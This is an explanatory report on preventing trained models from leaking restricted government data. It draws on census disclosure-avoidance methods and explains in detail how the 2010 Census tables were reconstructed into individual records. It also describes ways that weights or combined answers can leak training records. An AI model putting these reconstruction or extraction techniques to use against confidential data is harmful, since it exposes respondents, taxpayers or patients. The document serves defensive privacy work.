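# Preventing trained models from leaking restricted government data, with lessons from census disclosure control

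## Restricted government data and the ways a trained model can release it

Restricted government data are records that a government holds and may not freely publish or share, such as census answers, tax returns, health records and intelligence reports. Agencies still want to use them. Statistical agencies, for example, publish tables computed from records they keep secret. Over several decades they have developed methods, known as disclosure avoidance or statistical disclosure limitation, to stop people from inferring the secret records from the tables. A disclosure here is a release that lets someone learn confidential information about a person, a firm or a secret.

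A machine learning model is a newer product of the same general kind. An agency or its contractor trains it on confidential records, and the finished model can reveal parts of those records to people who have no right to see them. Whether the statisticians' methods can help prevent this depends on how much a trained model has in common with a published table.

### What the law protects

Census answers have some of the strictest protection in American law. Under section 9 of the U.S. Code's *Title 13*, the statute that governs the Census Bureau, government staff may use the answers only for statistics. They may not publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's or business's data, and only sworn staff may examine individual reports. Section 8 lets the Bureau supply tabulations that do not disclose what any particular respondent reported. Under section 214, violators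 face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* page. NIST's *SP 800-188*, a 2023 guide to removing identities from government datasets, states that personal census records stay confidential for 72 years and then go to the National Archives for release.

Many other agencies collect data under a pledge to use it only for statistics. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) makes that pledge binding. Under Section 3572 of *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, an agency may not disclose such data "in identifiable form" for any non-statistical use without the respondent's informed consent. An employee or agent who willfully discloses it commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The act defines "identifiable form" broadly as "any representation of information"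 from which someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, directly or indirectly, and the definition is not limited to files and tables. The act also limits how agencies use the data. Statistical purposes involve describing or analyzing groups without identifying their members, so an agency that trained a model on pledged data to pick out people for investigation would very likely break the law even if the model never leaked a record.

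Section 6103 of the U.S. Code's *Title 26* protects tax "return information", which includes a taxpayer's identity, income, deductions and debts, and whether the return is under examination. The section makes an exception for data in a form that nobody can associate with a particular taxpayer. *6103 information in resume* (2025), a short piece of IRS legal advice, limits that exception to statistical studies and similar compilations. It cites a 1987 Supreme Court ruling that return information stays confidential even with the identifiers removed. By that reasoning, a tax return that a model reproduced without the taxpayer's name would still be protected.

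The rules for health data are somewhat more flexible. A federal privacy rule allows patient records to be shared after de-identification, which removes the information that ties them to a person. NIST quotes the health department's guidance that even properly de-identified records carry a very small risk of identification.

These rules differ. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order to the department's two statistical agencies, notes "meaningful differences" between the statute for census data and the one for data that the Bureau of Economic Analysis collects, including in the level of protection. A model trained on several agencies' records would have to satisfy several laws at once.

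Classified information follows different rules, set by the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still governed classification in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). It has three levels, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorized disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Confidential is the name of a level here, whereas statistical law uses the word in its everyday sense. "Restricted Data", with capitals, is a separate term for nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that a lawful government task requires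 that specific information. For exceptionally vulnerable information, senior officials can set up special access programs, which admit only a small number of people.

Statistical law protects respondents, and agencies can usually publish their data by combining it. They can publish a county's average income, for example, but not any one person's income. Combining data can have the opposite effect under the classification order, which protects the information itself, whether or not it concerns a person. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not. Classified information also remains classified when someone restates it in a new form, and that person must carry the old markings over to the new document. A summary of secret reports is normally as secret as the reports, unless it leaves out the secret part.

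### Tables, microdata and three kinds of disclosure

Statistical agencies release data mainly as microdata and tables. Microdata have one record for each person, household or firm, with a value for each variable, such as age 34, female, nurse, two children. Tables hold totals over many records. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a handbook for federal agencies revised in 2005, divides tables into counts (how many nurses live in a county) and magnitudes (how much the county's steel firms earned). Magnitude tables matter most for businesses, since one large firm can make up nearly all of a total.

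The handbook also adopts a standard division of disclosures by what the outsider learns.

- **Identity disclosure** happens when someone works out whom a record describes. A file without names contains a 41-year-old female veterinarian with five children in a small county, and a neighbor recognizes her.
- **Attribute disclosure** happens when the release reveals something sensitive about a known person. If a table shows that all the students in a class had traces of cannabis in their systems, anyone who knows a student in that class has learned something about that student, without finding any particular record.
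- **Inferential disclosure** happens when the release lets someone estimate a person's characteristic more accurately than before. Published data show that income closely follows house size in a town, and a visitor looks at a house and makes a good guess at the owner's income.

Each of these can happen with tables as well as microdata. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, give the example of a table that could reveal that the only female accountant from Cornwall in the data had died of a new Covid variant.

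Inferential disclosure is harder to deal with, because the guess about the homeowner in the example would be just as good if the homeowner had never answered the survey. An agency could prevent it completely only by publishing nothing of interest, and NIST accepts that the risk remains as long as the data contain any information. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What types of disclosures can take place* treats it as outside the scope of disclosure control, which it describes as preventing identity and attribute disclosure. Federal definitions are less clear-cut, and the disagreement matters more for models because people build them to make predictions.

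*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of the published census tables could be turned back into individual records. Agencies had long wrongly assumed that tables were safer than microdata, and protected them less. For the 2010 Census, the Census Bureau released individual records only as a 10 percent sample, with no area smaller than 100,000 people, but it published tables for single census blocks, some of which have one resident.

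The Census Bureau's own researchers, with outside collaborators, attacked the Bureau's 2010 publications to test whether the old protections still held. They did not, so the Bureau designed a new system for 2020. People sometimes call this work the "2020 Census reconstruction attack", which wrongly suggests that outsiders broke into the 2020 Census.

### What training does with the records

A model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a training program takes an example from the data, computes an answer with the current weights, measures how far it is from the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with other examples, often going through the whole collection several times. For a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, the right answer is whether the patient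 returned. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, it is the next word or word fragment in a text.

A trained model normally contains only weights and none of its training examples. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that some types of model, such as support vector machines, store some of their training records directly, so anyone who receives the model file also receives those records.

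Training from scratch starts from random weights, so everything the finished model contains about the world comes from its training data. Fine-tuning starts from weights already trained, usually on a huge body of public text, and continues training them on a smaller, specialized collection. An agency that wanted a language model to work with its case files would probably fine-tune one, since training from scratch takes vastly more text and computing. The confidential files then affect only the last stage, but this gives little protection because the collection is small and the program may go over each file more than once. If the starting model is public, anyone who has both versions can also compare them, knowing that the differences came from the fine-tuning. Statisticians call a similar technique differencing, in which someone subtracts one published total from another to find the single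 respondent counted in only one of them.

A very small model makes the connection with tables exact. Suppose an agency has the incomes of three men ($40,000, $50,000 and $60,000) and one woman ($90,000), and fits the formula

income = *a* + *b* × *w*

where *w* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The best fit sets *a* to the men's average, $50,000, and *a* + *b* to the women's average, so *b* is $40,000. These two weights are a two-cell table written another way, and because there is only one woman, adding them gives her exact income. Ritchie and colleagues describe this case as a table that someone has mistakenly turned into a regression. They regard ordinary regressions as safe in practice, since each coefficient blends all the records together. But they do not think that this reassurance extends automatically to machine learning models, which have far more parameters and can bend to fit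 unusual individuals.

Let *D* be the secret records. A published table is a function of them, *f*(*D*). A trained model's weights are another function, *g*(*D*, *r*), where *r* stands for the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. In both cases, an outsider sees the result and tries to infer *D* from it. This similarity is a good but limited reason to apply lessons from census disclosure control to trained models.

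A trained model differs from a table in at least two ways. The first is that nobody can read a model's contents by eye, whereas a reviewer can look down a table and notice a cell with one person in it. Ritchie and colleagues, writing about models of medical records and consumer data, say that a very large statistical model might have a hundred or more coefficients, while a machine learning model may have millions of parameters, usually in a file that no person can read. Large language models have billions of weights, and a reviewer can't look up a given taxpayer in any particular place among them.

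The other difference is that a model answers an unlimited number of questions. The 2010 Census produced more than 150 billion statistics, but they were a fixed list that the Bureau could test before or after publication. A language model has no such list because its output depends on what the user types. A reviewer who tries a million questions without finding a leak learns only about those questions and perhaps similar ones.

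### Who is on the receiving end

A published table goes to everyone in the same form, but the risk of a model leaking data depends heavily on who has access and to what.

Some people can only send the model questions through a website or a program. They get back an answer and perhaps a score for how probable the answer was. Security researchers call this black-box access. The agency keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can record the questions, limit their number, block certain answers, or switch the model off.

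Someone who holds the weights has white-box access and faces none of these controls. They can run the model privately as often as they like, compute the exact probability it gives to any sentence, remove any filter outside the model, and train it further. Releasing the weights is also effectively permanent. NIST warns agencies that recalling a published dataset is difficult if not impossible, and the same is true of weights once other people have copied them.

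Another risk is the insider who is cleared for some of the data but not all. Statistical agencies have a mild form of this problem. CIPSEA lets them appoint outside researchers as agents, who work with confidential records in research data centers and may take out only results that the agency has reviewed. With classified information, the ordinary user is only partly cleared. For example, a naval analyst with a Secret clearance might use a model trained on both Secret reports and a compartment, a body of classified information open only to people approved for it, that the analyst can't access. With paper files the agency can manage this, because the classification order requires each document to show which portions are classified and at what level, and a records officer can hold back a paragraph. A model's weights aren't divided into marked portions. All the training reports helped to set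 the weights that produce each answer, and the answer has no markings, so the analyst may have no way of knowing that it came from the compartment. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data would make this a practical problem.

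## Suppression, coarsening and swapping in published statistics

Census Bureau staff once protected tables by "eyeballing" them for revealing numbers, according to the Bureau's *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021). Fixed procedures gradually replaced this practice. For the 1970 and 1980 censuses, the Bureau withheld certain tables for areas with few people or households, and from 1990 it swapped details between similar households before making the tables, according to *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* by the Population Reference Bureau, a research nonprofit. Throughout the period, agencies also published many figures in less detail than their data allowed.

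### Deciding which numbers are unsafe

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of respondents for each cell, or entry, in a table. McKenna and Haubach (2019), in *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, give three as the Census Bureau's usual minimum. A person alone in a cell can easily find herself there, and so can anyone who knows her. If two people share the cell, either one can subtract her own data and perhaps identify the other. If three people share it, anyone who subtracts her own data is still left with the combined data of the other two.

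The rule ignores cells with a count of zero, even though these can also reveal information about individuals. In the earlier example, the zero under "no traces" reveals that every student in the class had traces of cannabis in their system.

The IRS sets higher minimums for business statistics that use tax data: at least 5 firms behind a national figure, 10 behind a state figure, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code. In 2019 the Census Bureau was considering a general increase in the minimum from 3 to 5, after a member of its review board studied the question.

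A minimum count of firms is not enough to protect business totals, because one firm can be far larger than the rest. Suppose a county has three steel firms with sales of $100 million, $40 million and $5 million, and the agency publishes only the total, $145 million. The cell has three firms, so it passes a minimum count of three. But the second firm can subtract its $40 million and conclude that the largest firm sold at most $105 million, which is only 5 percent too high.

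The p-percent rule, one of several that the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology covers in its handbook, is meant to catch such cases. Let *T* be the cell's total, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ its largest and second-largest contributions. The cell is unsafe if

*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

The left side is the combined sales of all the smaller firms, which is also the error in the second firm's estimate of the largest firm's sales. If the agency sets *p* at 10, the error must be at least 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. The smaller firms' sales total only $5 million, so the cell is unsafe. If the smallest firm had sold $15 million, the second firm would have known only that its rival sold at most $115 million, and the cell would have passed.

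Checking this pair of firms covers all the others, because the second-largest firm has the most to subtract when it estimates the largest firm's sales, and a given error is a smaller percentage of those sales than of any other firm's. The Census Bureau protects whole companies, so a company with three factories in a cell counts as one contributor. The rule assumes that competitors don't share their figures. If the two smaller steel firms did, they could work out the largest firm's sales exactly, whatever *p* was.

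### Withholding a number and protecting the gap

The agency now withholds the unsafe total, and the Census Bureau would print a "D" in its place. This is primary suppression. It does little by itself if the table also has row and column totals. Suppose these are the true sales in three counties, in millions of dollars:

| | Steel | Timber | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 145 | 60 | 95 | 300 |
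| Central | 80 | 120 | 50 | 250 |
| South | 75 | 70 | 105 | 250 |
| Total | 300 | 250 | 250 | 800 |

If the agency withholds only North's steel sales, anyone can subtract timber and food from the county's total: 300 − 60 − 95 = 145. So it must withhold a second number in that row. It needs another in the steel column too, since the same subtraction works downward. Those two extra gaps then need protection of their own, and a fourth one, where their row and column meet, provides it. Statisticians call the three additional gaps complementary suppressions. The agency publishes this:

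| | Steel | Timber | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | D | D | 95 | 300 |
| Central | D | D | 50 | 250 |
| South | 75 | 70 | 105 | 250 |
| Total | 300 | 250 | 250 | 800 |

The totals still limit what the hidden figures can be. If North's steel sales are *x*, then North's timber sales must be 205 − *x*, Central's steel sales 225 − *x*, and Central's timber sales *x* − 25. None of these can be negative, so *x* lies between 25 and 205. That range is wide enough to protect the largest steel firm. The second firm can subtract its own 40 from 205, but it learns only that its rival sold at most $165 million.

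The result depends on which numbers the agency withholds. If North's timber firms had sold $3 million instead of $60 million, the top of the range would have been $148 million. The second firm could then have put its rival at no more than $108 million, which is closer than the 10 percent rule allows. Withholding a cell of zero gives no protection. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary, describes the aim as making the risky cells ambiguous enough while withholding the least information. In this small table, the agency had to withhold three safe numbers to protect one unsafe one.

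McKenna and Haubach consider it practically impossible to choose the extra cells to withhold correctly by hand, except in the smallest tables. The Census Bureau uses linear programming, a method for finding the highest or lowest value a quantity can take under a set of equations and limits. Outsiders can run the same calculation on the published table, so the Bureau has also used it to check its own work for cells with too little protection. For the American Community Survey, a large household survey, the Bureau takes the cruder approach of withholding some tables entirely.

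Agencies usually keep the value of *p* secret, because knowing it can help an outsider narrow the range. Suppose an agency chooses its gaps so that the top of each range is exactly 20 percent above the true figure. Someone who knows that percentage and calculates a top of 120 can divide by 1.2 to get the true figure, 100.

### Publishing less detail

Coarsening keeps a number in the table but makes it less precise. When the Census Bureau made custom tables from the 2000 and 2010 censuses, it left zeros alone, changed every count from 1 to 7 into a 4, and rounded larger counts to the nearest multiple of 5. A neighborhood with 2 residents in their nineties, 6 in their eighties and 14 in their seventies would appear as 4, 4 and 15, and readers couldn't tell whether a 4 stood for one person or seven. The Bureau rounded totals separately, so the published parts didn't always add up to the published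 total. In this example, the parts add up to 23, but the true total of 22 would appear as 20.

Rounding has to change the stored number. McKenna and Haubach warn researchers that a spreadsheet or statistics program may display a rounded figure but keep the exact one in the file. Agencies also combine rounding with minimum counts, as the UK did for some census outputs, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Overview of statistical disclosure control*.

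Another kind of coarsening merges categories until no small counts remain, for example by replacing single years of age with ten-year bands. This works well for one table, but if several are published, their bands have to match. If one table counts 12 residents aged 65 and over, and another counts 11 aged 67 and over, a reader learns that exactly one resident is 65 or 66.

Federal agencies have long used coarsening in their statistics, but PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* notes that they have generally used it alongside other methods and not as the main defense. The Commerce Department made coarsening its preferred method in June 2026, in the same order that banned noise infusion.

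For microdata, the Census Bureau first removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers, then top-codes extreme values. For an income variable, it finds the cutoffs for the top 0.5 percent of all values and the top 3 percent of values above zero, and uses whichever is higher. It replaces every value above that cutoff with the same number, such as the cutoff itself or the average of the values above it. A file can then show that a household is very rich without showing that its income was $83,412,000. At least three values must fall above the cutoff, for the same reason that a table cell needs three people.

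Rare categories can be as revealing as high incomes. If a category in the file, such as an occupation, covers fewer than 10,000 people or households nationwide, the Bureau merges it with another. The Bureau also alters the records of the few people who would still stand out. McKenna and Haubach give the examples of a practicing physician aged 15 and a woman who had seven children at one birth.

Sampling protects people by leaving most of them out. Suppose a neighbor finds one 41-year-old female veterinarian in a 10 percent census sample. The sample may have missed several others in the area, so the neighbor can't be sure that the record belongs to the one she knows. This protection is weaker if only one person in the area could fit the description, or if the neighbor already knows that her acquaintance is in the sample.

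A geographic population floor makes such cases rarer. Any area that the file identifies must have at least 100,000 people, and files with more detail about each person need larger areas. For example, the Bureau released a 5 percent sample from the 2000 Census with the usual floor of 100,000, and a 1 percent sample with much more detail and a floor of 400,000. The floor applies to every combination of geographic variables. A file therefore can't identify an area of 150,000 people and also show who lives in a city and who lives in the countryside, because at least one of those two parts would have fewer than 100,000 people.

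### Swapping households

Swapping protects tables by changing some of the records behind them. The Census Bureau used it for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, though the details may have differed. Software first identified high-risk households, called "uniques" because each had a unique combination of certain characteristics. It matched each one with another household that shared a chosen set of characteristics but lived in a different small area, typically within the same county. It then exchanged the two households' locations and left their other answers unchanged. The Bureau made its tables from the altered file.

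Suppose the only Vietnamese family on a block has two adults and two children. The program finds a white family of the same size elsewhere in the county and swaps their locations. The tables then show the white family on the first block and the Vietnamese family on the second. Because the households are the same size, neither block's population changes, and all the county's totals stay correct. PRB describes a real case from 2010 in which the Bureau swapped the records of a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York, with those of an Asian household.

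Swapping is meant to keep someone who finds an unusual household in the tables from being certain that it lives in the area shown. People in dormitories, prisons and other group quarters don't belong to households that the Bureau could swap this way, so it replaced some of their data with artificial values.

The Bureau swapped only a small percentage of households and kept the exact percentage secret. If it had announced that it swapped 5 percent of the records of a certain kind, an outsider who matched one of them to a name would have known that the location had a 95 percent chance of being real. Publishing the selection rules would also have shown which records were most likely to be false. But the secrecy adds little protection if the true rate is low, since most of the outsider's matches will be right whether or not the outsider knows it. The secrecy also prevents honest users from estimating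 how much swapping has distorted their results. Researchers studying the method have to use a substitute. For example, *A refreshment stirred not shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) analyzes an algorithm "resembling" the 2010 system.

How much to keep secret is partly a matter of judgment. The UK's three census offices agreed on common methods for their latest censuses, but according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Annex A. Transparency of SDC methods and parameters* (2022), their settings would probably differ, and they might also differ in how much they disclosed about those settings.

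Abowd and colleagues explain that the Census Bureau made both its tables and its microdata for the 2010 Census from the same swapped file, which had a record for each of the 308,745,538 people counted. The Bureau kept that file confidential but published tables for individual blocks from it, with aggregation as the only further protection.

### Four breweries and bottlers

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a July blog post against the Commerce Department's order, uses a fictional example to show how totals can reveal the figures behind them. Dwork helped invent differential privacy, and one of the post's six co-signers, John Abowd, is the first author of the census reconstruction study. The signers therefore have a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check the algebra in the example.

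A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency can't publish any firm's number of employees, so it groups the firms in pairs and publishes five totals. The post gives no figures, so suppose the North Bend brewery has 30 employees and the bottler 12, while the South Bend brewery has 20 and the bottler 8.

| Total | Firms included | Employees |
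|---|---|---|
| A: beer-related firms in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 42 |
| B: beer-related firms in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 28 |
| C: brewing in the county | Both breweries | 50 |
| D: bottling in the county | Both bottlers | 20 |
| E: publicly owned firms | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 38 |

The first four totals are the margins of a two-by-two table with every cell withheld. As in the steel example, they leave a range, and the North Bend brewery could have anywhere from 22 to 42 employees. The fifth total removes all the doubt. Add C and E, and the sum contains the North Bend brewery twice, plus both South Bend firms. Subtract B, which is those two South Bend firms, and only the brewery is left, counted twice:

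North Bend brewery = (C + E − B) / 2 = (50 + 38 − 28) / 2 = 30

Subtraction gives the other three firms' employment. The North Bend bottler has A − 30 = 12 employees, the South Bend brewery has C − 30 = 20, and the South Bend bottler has E − 30 = 8. The totals together reveal the employment of all four firms, even though each total covers more than one firm.

The example has a weakness as a criticism of the older methods. Each total covers only two firms, so either a minimum count of three or the p-percent rule would have blocked all five. But a slightly different example passes both rules. It uses the same four firms and publishes four totals, each leaving out a different firm: 40, 58, 50 and 62. Every total covers three firms and passes the p-percent rule with *p* at 10. The totals add up to 210 and count each firm three times, so the four firms have 210 / 3 = 70 employees between them.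 The total without the North Bend brewery is 40, so the brewery has 30, and the same subtraction gives the other three.

Both rules apply to one cell at a time, while an attacker can combine every cell the agency has ever published. The example doesn't support the post's conclusion that coarsening can't be fixed, because the agency could restore the range of 22 to 42 by withholding total E. But to notice the problem, it has to check all its overlapping tables together. McKenna and Haubach report that the Census Bureau's software can handle linked tables, but that the tables of the economic census, the Bureau's survey of businesses, are about the largest it can manage.

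Screening a trained model's answers one at a time would have the same weakness. One answer might reveal that a patient with a rare disease lives in a certain county, and another that the patient is a retired judge. A filter could reasonably pass either answer, but a user who combined them might be able to identify the patient.

### Where the older methods still work

Dwork and the co-signers accept that coarsening and suppression were satisfactory for most national statistics, including the Principal Federal Economic Indicators, an official list of closely watched figures such as GDP and unemployment. A national sales total may combine thousands of firms, so subtracting one firm's figure reveals almost nothing about any other firm's. National statistics also have fewer detailed breakdowns to combine. The signers say the methods failed when agencies applied them to people and businesses in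 small places or narrow industries.

Most household surveys are also easier to protect. They question so few people that figures for a small town would be unreliable anyway, and agencies publish results only for states or the whole country. Outsiders usually don't know who took part. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) still leaves room for simple methods, since it allows different solutions for different datasets, depending on the risk.

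A census has none of these advantages, because it is meant to include everyone and is valuable largely for its detail about small places. McKenna and Haubach count at least 5.4 billion independent statistics that the Bureau published from the 2010 Census. That is about 17 for every person in the country, compared with the one per firm needed in the brewery example.

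## How published census tables were turned back into individual records

The totals in the brewery example were exact, but small errors in published figures are often not enough to stop someone from solving the equations. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that someone with counts for enough different groups of people in a database can rebuild almost the whole database, provided that each count is off by much less than the square root of the number of records. Census Bureau researchers later rebuilt records from the 2010 Census tables.

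### Solving for people's secrets

Suppose three people live on a street, and a database records whether each of them receives disability benefits. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for Ann, Ben and Carl, with 1 for someone who receives benefits and 0 for someone who doesn't. The agency publishes two counts. Both of the street's homeowners, Ann and Carl, receive benefits, and so does one of the two residents over sixty, Ann and Ben:

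*a* + *c* = 2

*a* + *b* = 1

The first equation makes *a* and *c* both 1, and the second then makes *b* 0. Because each unknown can only be 0 or 1, these two equations determine all three, which two equations normally can't do. Anyone who knows who owns a home and who is over sixty can therefore work out all three secrets, even though the agency never answered a question about a named person.

Errors in the counts make reconstruction harder but not impossible. Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the first of Dinur and Nissim's two attacks, in which the attacker has a count for every possible group. Suppose a street has 100 residents, and the agency publishes how many people in each group receive benefits, with each count wrong by up to 5. If the attacker's guess at who receives benefits misses 11 recipients, one of the counts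 covers exactly those 11 people. The agency must have published at least 6 for that group, while the guess implies 0. The gap is larger than 5, so the attacker can reject the guess without knowing which people it got wrong. The same reasoning rules out a guess that wrongly includes 11 people. Any guess that is within 5 of every count therefore has at most 10 mistakes of each kind, and is right about at least 80 of the 100 residents.

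Nobody could carry out this attack in practice, because 100 people form about 10³⁰ different groups. The second attack uses randomly chosen groups and needs far fewer counts, roughly in proportion to the number of people, but the counts must be more accurate. The attacker uses linear programming to find a number between 0 and 1 for each person that keeps every count nearly right, then rounds each number to 0 or 1. If no count is off by more than *e*, the number of people the attacker gets wrong is very likely to be at most a constant times *e*². If the constant is 1, errors of up to 10 in a database of 10,000 people would leave at most 100 people wrong. Errors of 100 would allow 10,000 mistakes, which is everyone in the database, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

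Later researchers showed that an efficient attack is still possible when a quarter of the counts are badly wrong. Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary of these results, which is that "overly accurate answers to too many questions" will destroy privacy.

Larger errors block this attack, but they don't necessarily make the data private. Suppose an agency picks a random half of the 10,000 people, counts only them and doubles the results. Its counts for large groups will typically be off by around 50, and sometimes by well over 100. Nobody can rebuild the whole database from these counts, since half of the records weren't used. But the method doesn't really protect the people in the chosen half, because the agency could follow it and still reveal everything about them.

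### From tables to equations

The Bureau calculated the 2010 Census tables directly from the swapped file, so an attacker trying to rebuild that file had exact counts, which is more than the theorem requires.

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 table sets, and Abowd and colleagues used only 34 of those sets. Eighteen of the 34 cover blocks, and the other 16 cover census tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks. The tables count people by sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. The tract tables give single years of age up to 99, while most of the block tables use bands, such as 25 to 29.

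The team set up an unknown for each kind of person who might live on a block. The census tables recognized any combination of six racial categories, which makes 63 possibilities. With two sexes, two ethnicities (Hispanic or not) and 111 ages from 0 to 110, a block could contain 27,972 kinds of people. Every published figure is a sum of some of these unknowns. The number of non-Hispanic White men aged 25 to 29, for example, is the number aged 25 plus the number aged 26, and so on up to 29. In matrix form, the equations are

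*Ax* = *c*

where *x* lists how many people there are of each kind, *c* lists the published figures, and *A* records which kinds of people each figure counts. Every entry in *x* must be a whole number, and none can be negative.

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) estimates that the whole 2010 Census had about 5 trillion unknowns at the block level, but only a few billion independent statistics to solve for them. This gap gives people less protection than it seems to, because small blocks have so many zeros in their tables that most of the unknowns can be eliminated immediately. If a table shows that a block has no residents who are Asian, alone or in combination with another race, then every unknown for such residents must be zero, which removes just over half of the block's 27,972 unknowns.

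The team gave the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial program that can solve equations whose answers must be whole numbers. To limit the search, they used the counts in the table of sex by age as upper limits. If a block has 50 women aged 22 to 24, it can't have more than 50 Hispanic Asian women aged 22. The program stopped at the first set of records that reproduced all the published figures. When several sets fitted, the team did not try to pick the most realistic one. The resulting file had one record for each person counted, giving the person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

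One block in Yankton, South Dakota, is simple enough to reconstruct by hand. The race table shows a single resident, who is White. The table of sex by age for White residents has one entry, a man aged 25 to 29. A third table shows that he isn't Hispanic. Together, the tables give his complete record as a non-Hispanic White man aged 25 to 29.

Reconstructing the records for a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, takes more steps. The tables of sex and age show 6 males and 10 females, each with an age or an age band. The race table shows 4 White residents and 12 Black residents, and another table shows that none is Hispanic. A table for White residents lists a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Those are all 4 White residents, so everyone else on the block is Black. Women aged 55 to 59 are the only sex and age group that includes both races, with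 one White woman and two Black women. Only one set of 16 records fits the tables.

### How wrong a reconstruction can be

Larger blocks often have more than one solution. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. But the number of solutions matters little if they are nearly the same. Suppose the tables place ten residents in five-year age bands and leave their exact ages open. That allows 5¹⁰ solutions, or nearly 10 million, but they differ only in whether someone is, say, 31 or 33.

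Abowd and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the solutions can be, which they call solution variability. After finding one reconstruction of a block, they had the program look for another that fits the same tables but differs from the first as much as possible. For a block of *N* people,

solution variability = 100 × *D* / 2*N*

where *D* is the difference between the two reconstructions, added up over all kinds of people. Changing one record lowers the number of one kind of person and raises the number of another, so each change adds 2 to *D*. The result is the percentage of records that differ.

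For example, suppose one table shows that a block has one man and one woman, and another shows that it has one Black resident and one White resident. The residents could be a Black man and a White woman, or a White man and a Black woman. These two reconstructions have no record in common, so the solution variability is 100 percent. If the agency also publishes the number of White women on the block, the variability falls to zero.

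An attacker can calculate solution variability from the published tables alone. The records in the Bureau's swapped file always fit the tables, because the Bureau made the tables from them. If only one set of records fits, the attacker knows it matches the file without seeing any confidential data. If the solution variability is 10 percent, at most a tenth of the reconstructed records can differ from the file, and those might be wrong in only one characteristic.

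Other software might produce a different reconstruction. Two solutions that each differ from a third by up to 10 percent can differ from each other by up to 20 percent, so the team doubled its figures to cover every possible reconstruction. Running the full calculation for the whole country would have taken too much computing, so the team simplified it by loosening the tract equations. That allowed extra solutions, which means the figures probably overstate the uncertainty.

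Even so, solution variability was zero for 70 percent of the 6.2 million populated blocks. These blocks had 97 million residents, a little under a third of the population, because most of the blocks with a single solution are small:

| Residents on the block | People living on blocks of this size (millions) | Share of them on blocks with only one solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 | 99.3% |
| 10–49 | 67.6 | 71.6% |
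| 50–99 | 69.1 | 31.1% |
| 100–249 | 80.0 | 11.4% |
| 250–499 | 42.9 | 2.7% |
| 500–999 | 27.0 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 or more | 14.0 | 1.2% |

Nationally, with age in bands, at most 20.1 percent of records could differ in any characteristic. The actual reconstruction did much better than this worst case, with 95.2 percent of its records matching the confidential swapped file.

### What two more tables added

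An earlier version of the attack used 32 table sets, and 82.9 million people lived on blocks with only one solution. The team then added two sets that count residents in all 63 racial categories, one for the whole population and one for adults. This raised the number by 14.3 million.

An extra table cannot make a reconstruction less certain, because any solution has to fit the new table as well as the old ones. The two additional sets don't include sex, and they divide age only into adults and children. A reviewer who looked at them separately would have had little reason to expect them to determine the sex, age band, race and ethnicity of everyone on thousands of blocks. They did so because the other 32 sets had already left few possibilities.

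By the same logic, 97 million is a minimum. The Bureau published 177 tables for blocks and 84 for tracts, and the team used 18 of the block tables and 16 of the tract tables. An attacker interested in one town could keep adding tables until only one solution remained for most of its residents, although the largest blocks might still have more than one.

### What the attack recovered

The attack rebuilt the swapped file, which differs somewhat from people's real answers. Abowd and colleagues compared the swapped file and the reconstruction with the original, unswapped records, again using age bands. The swapped file matched the original for 96.4 percent of people, and the reconstruction matched it for 91.9 percent. Bailie and colleagues attribute the close match to the low swap rate and the many totals that swapping left unchanged.

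Swapping made more difference on the smallest blocks, where the Bureau was more likely to alter records. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74.0 percent of the records in the swapped file matched the original. The reconstruction matched the original at the same rate because it was almost a perfect copy of the swapped file. On these blocks, combining people into tables had therefore added virtually no protection beyond the changes the Bureau had already made to the records.

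The reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker needs another source, such as a commercial database, to find out whom they describe. They also don't reliably give exact ages. The block tables divide age into 38 groups, with single years up to 21, then bands of two to five years, and one group for 85 and over. When the team required the exact age to match, agreement with the swapped file fell from 95.2 to 48.5 percent. The grouping protects children and young adults less, since their groups cover only a single year. The census also has information on children that is often missing from commercial databases.

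Race and ethnicity may not seem very private, and many people would mind more if a stranger learned that their child was adopted or that they were in a same-sex marriage. The 2010 tables also covered household relationships, which the team didn't use. They explain that an attacker could include these with the same method by adding more unknowns and equations.

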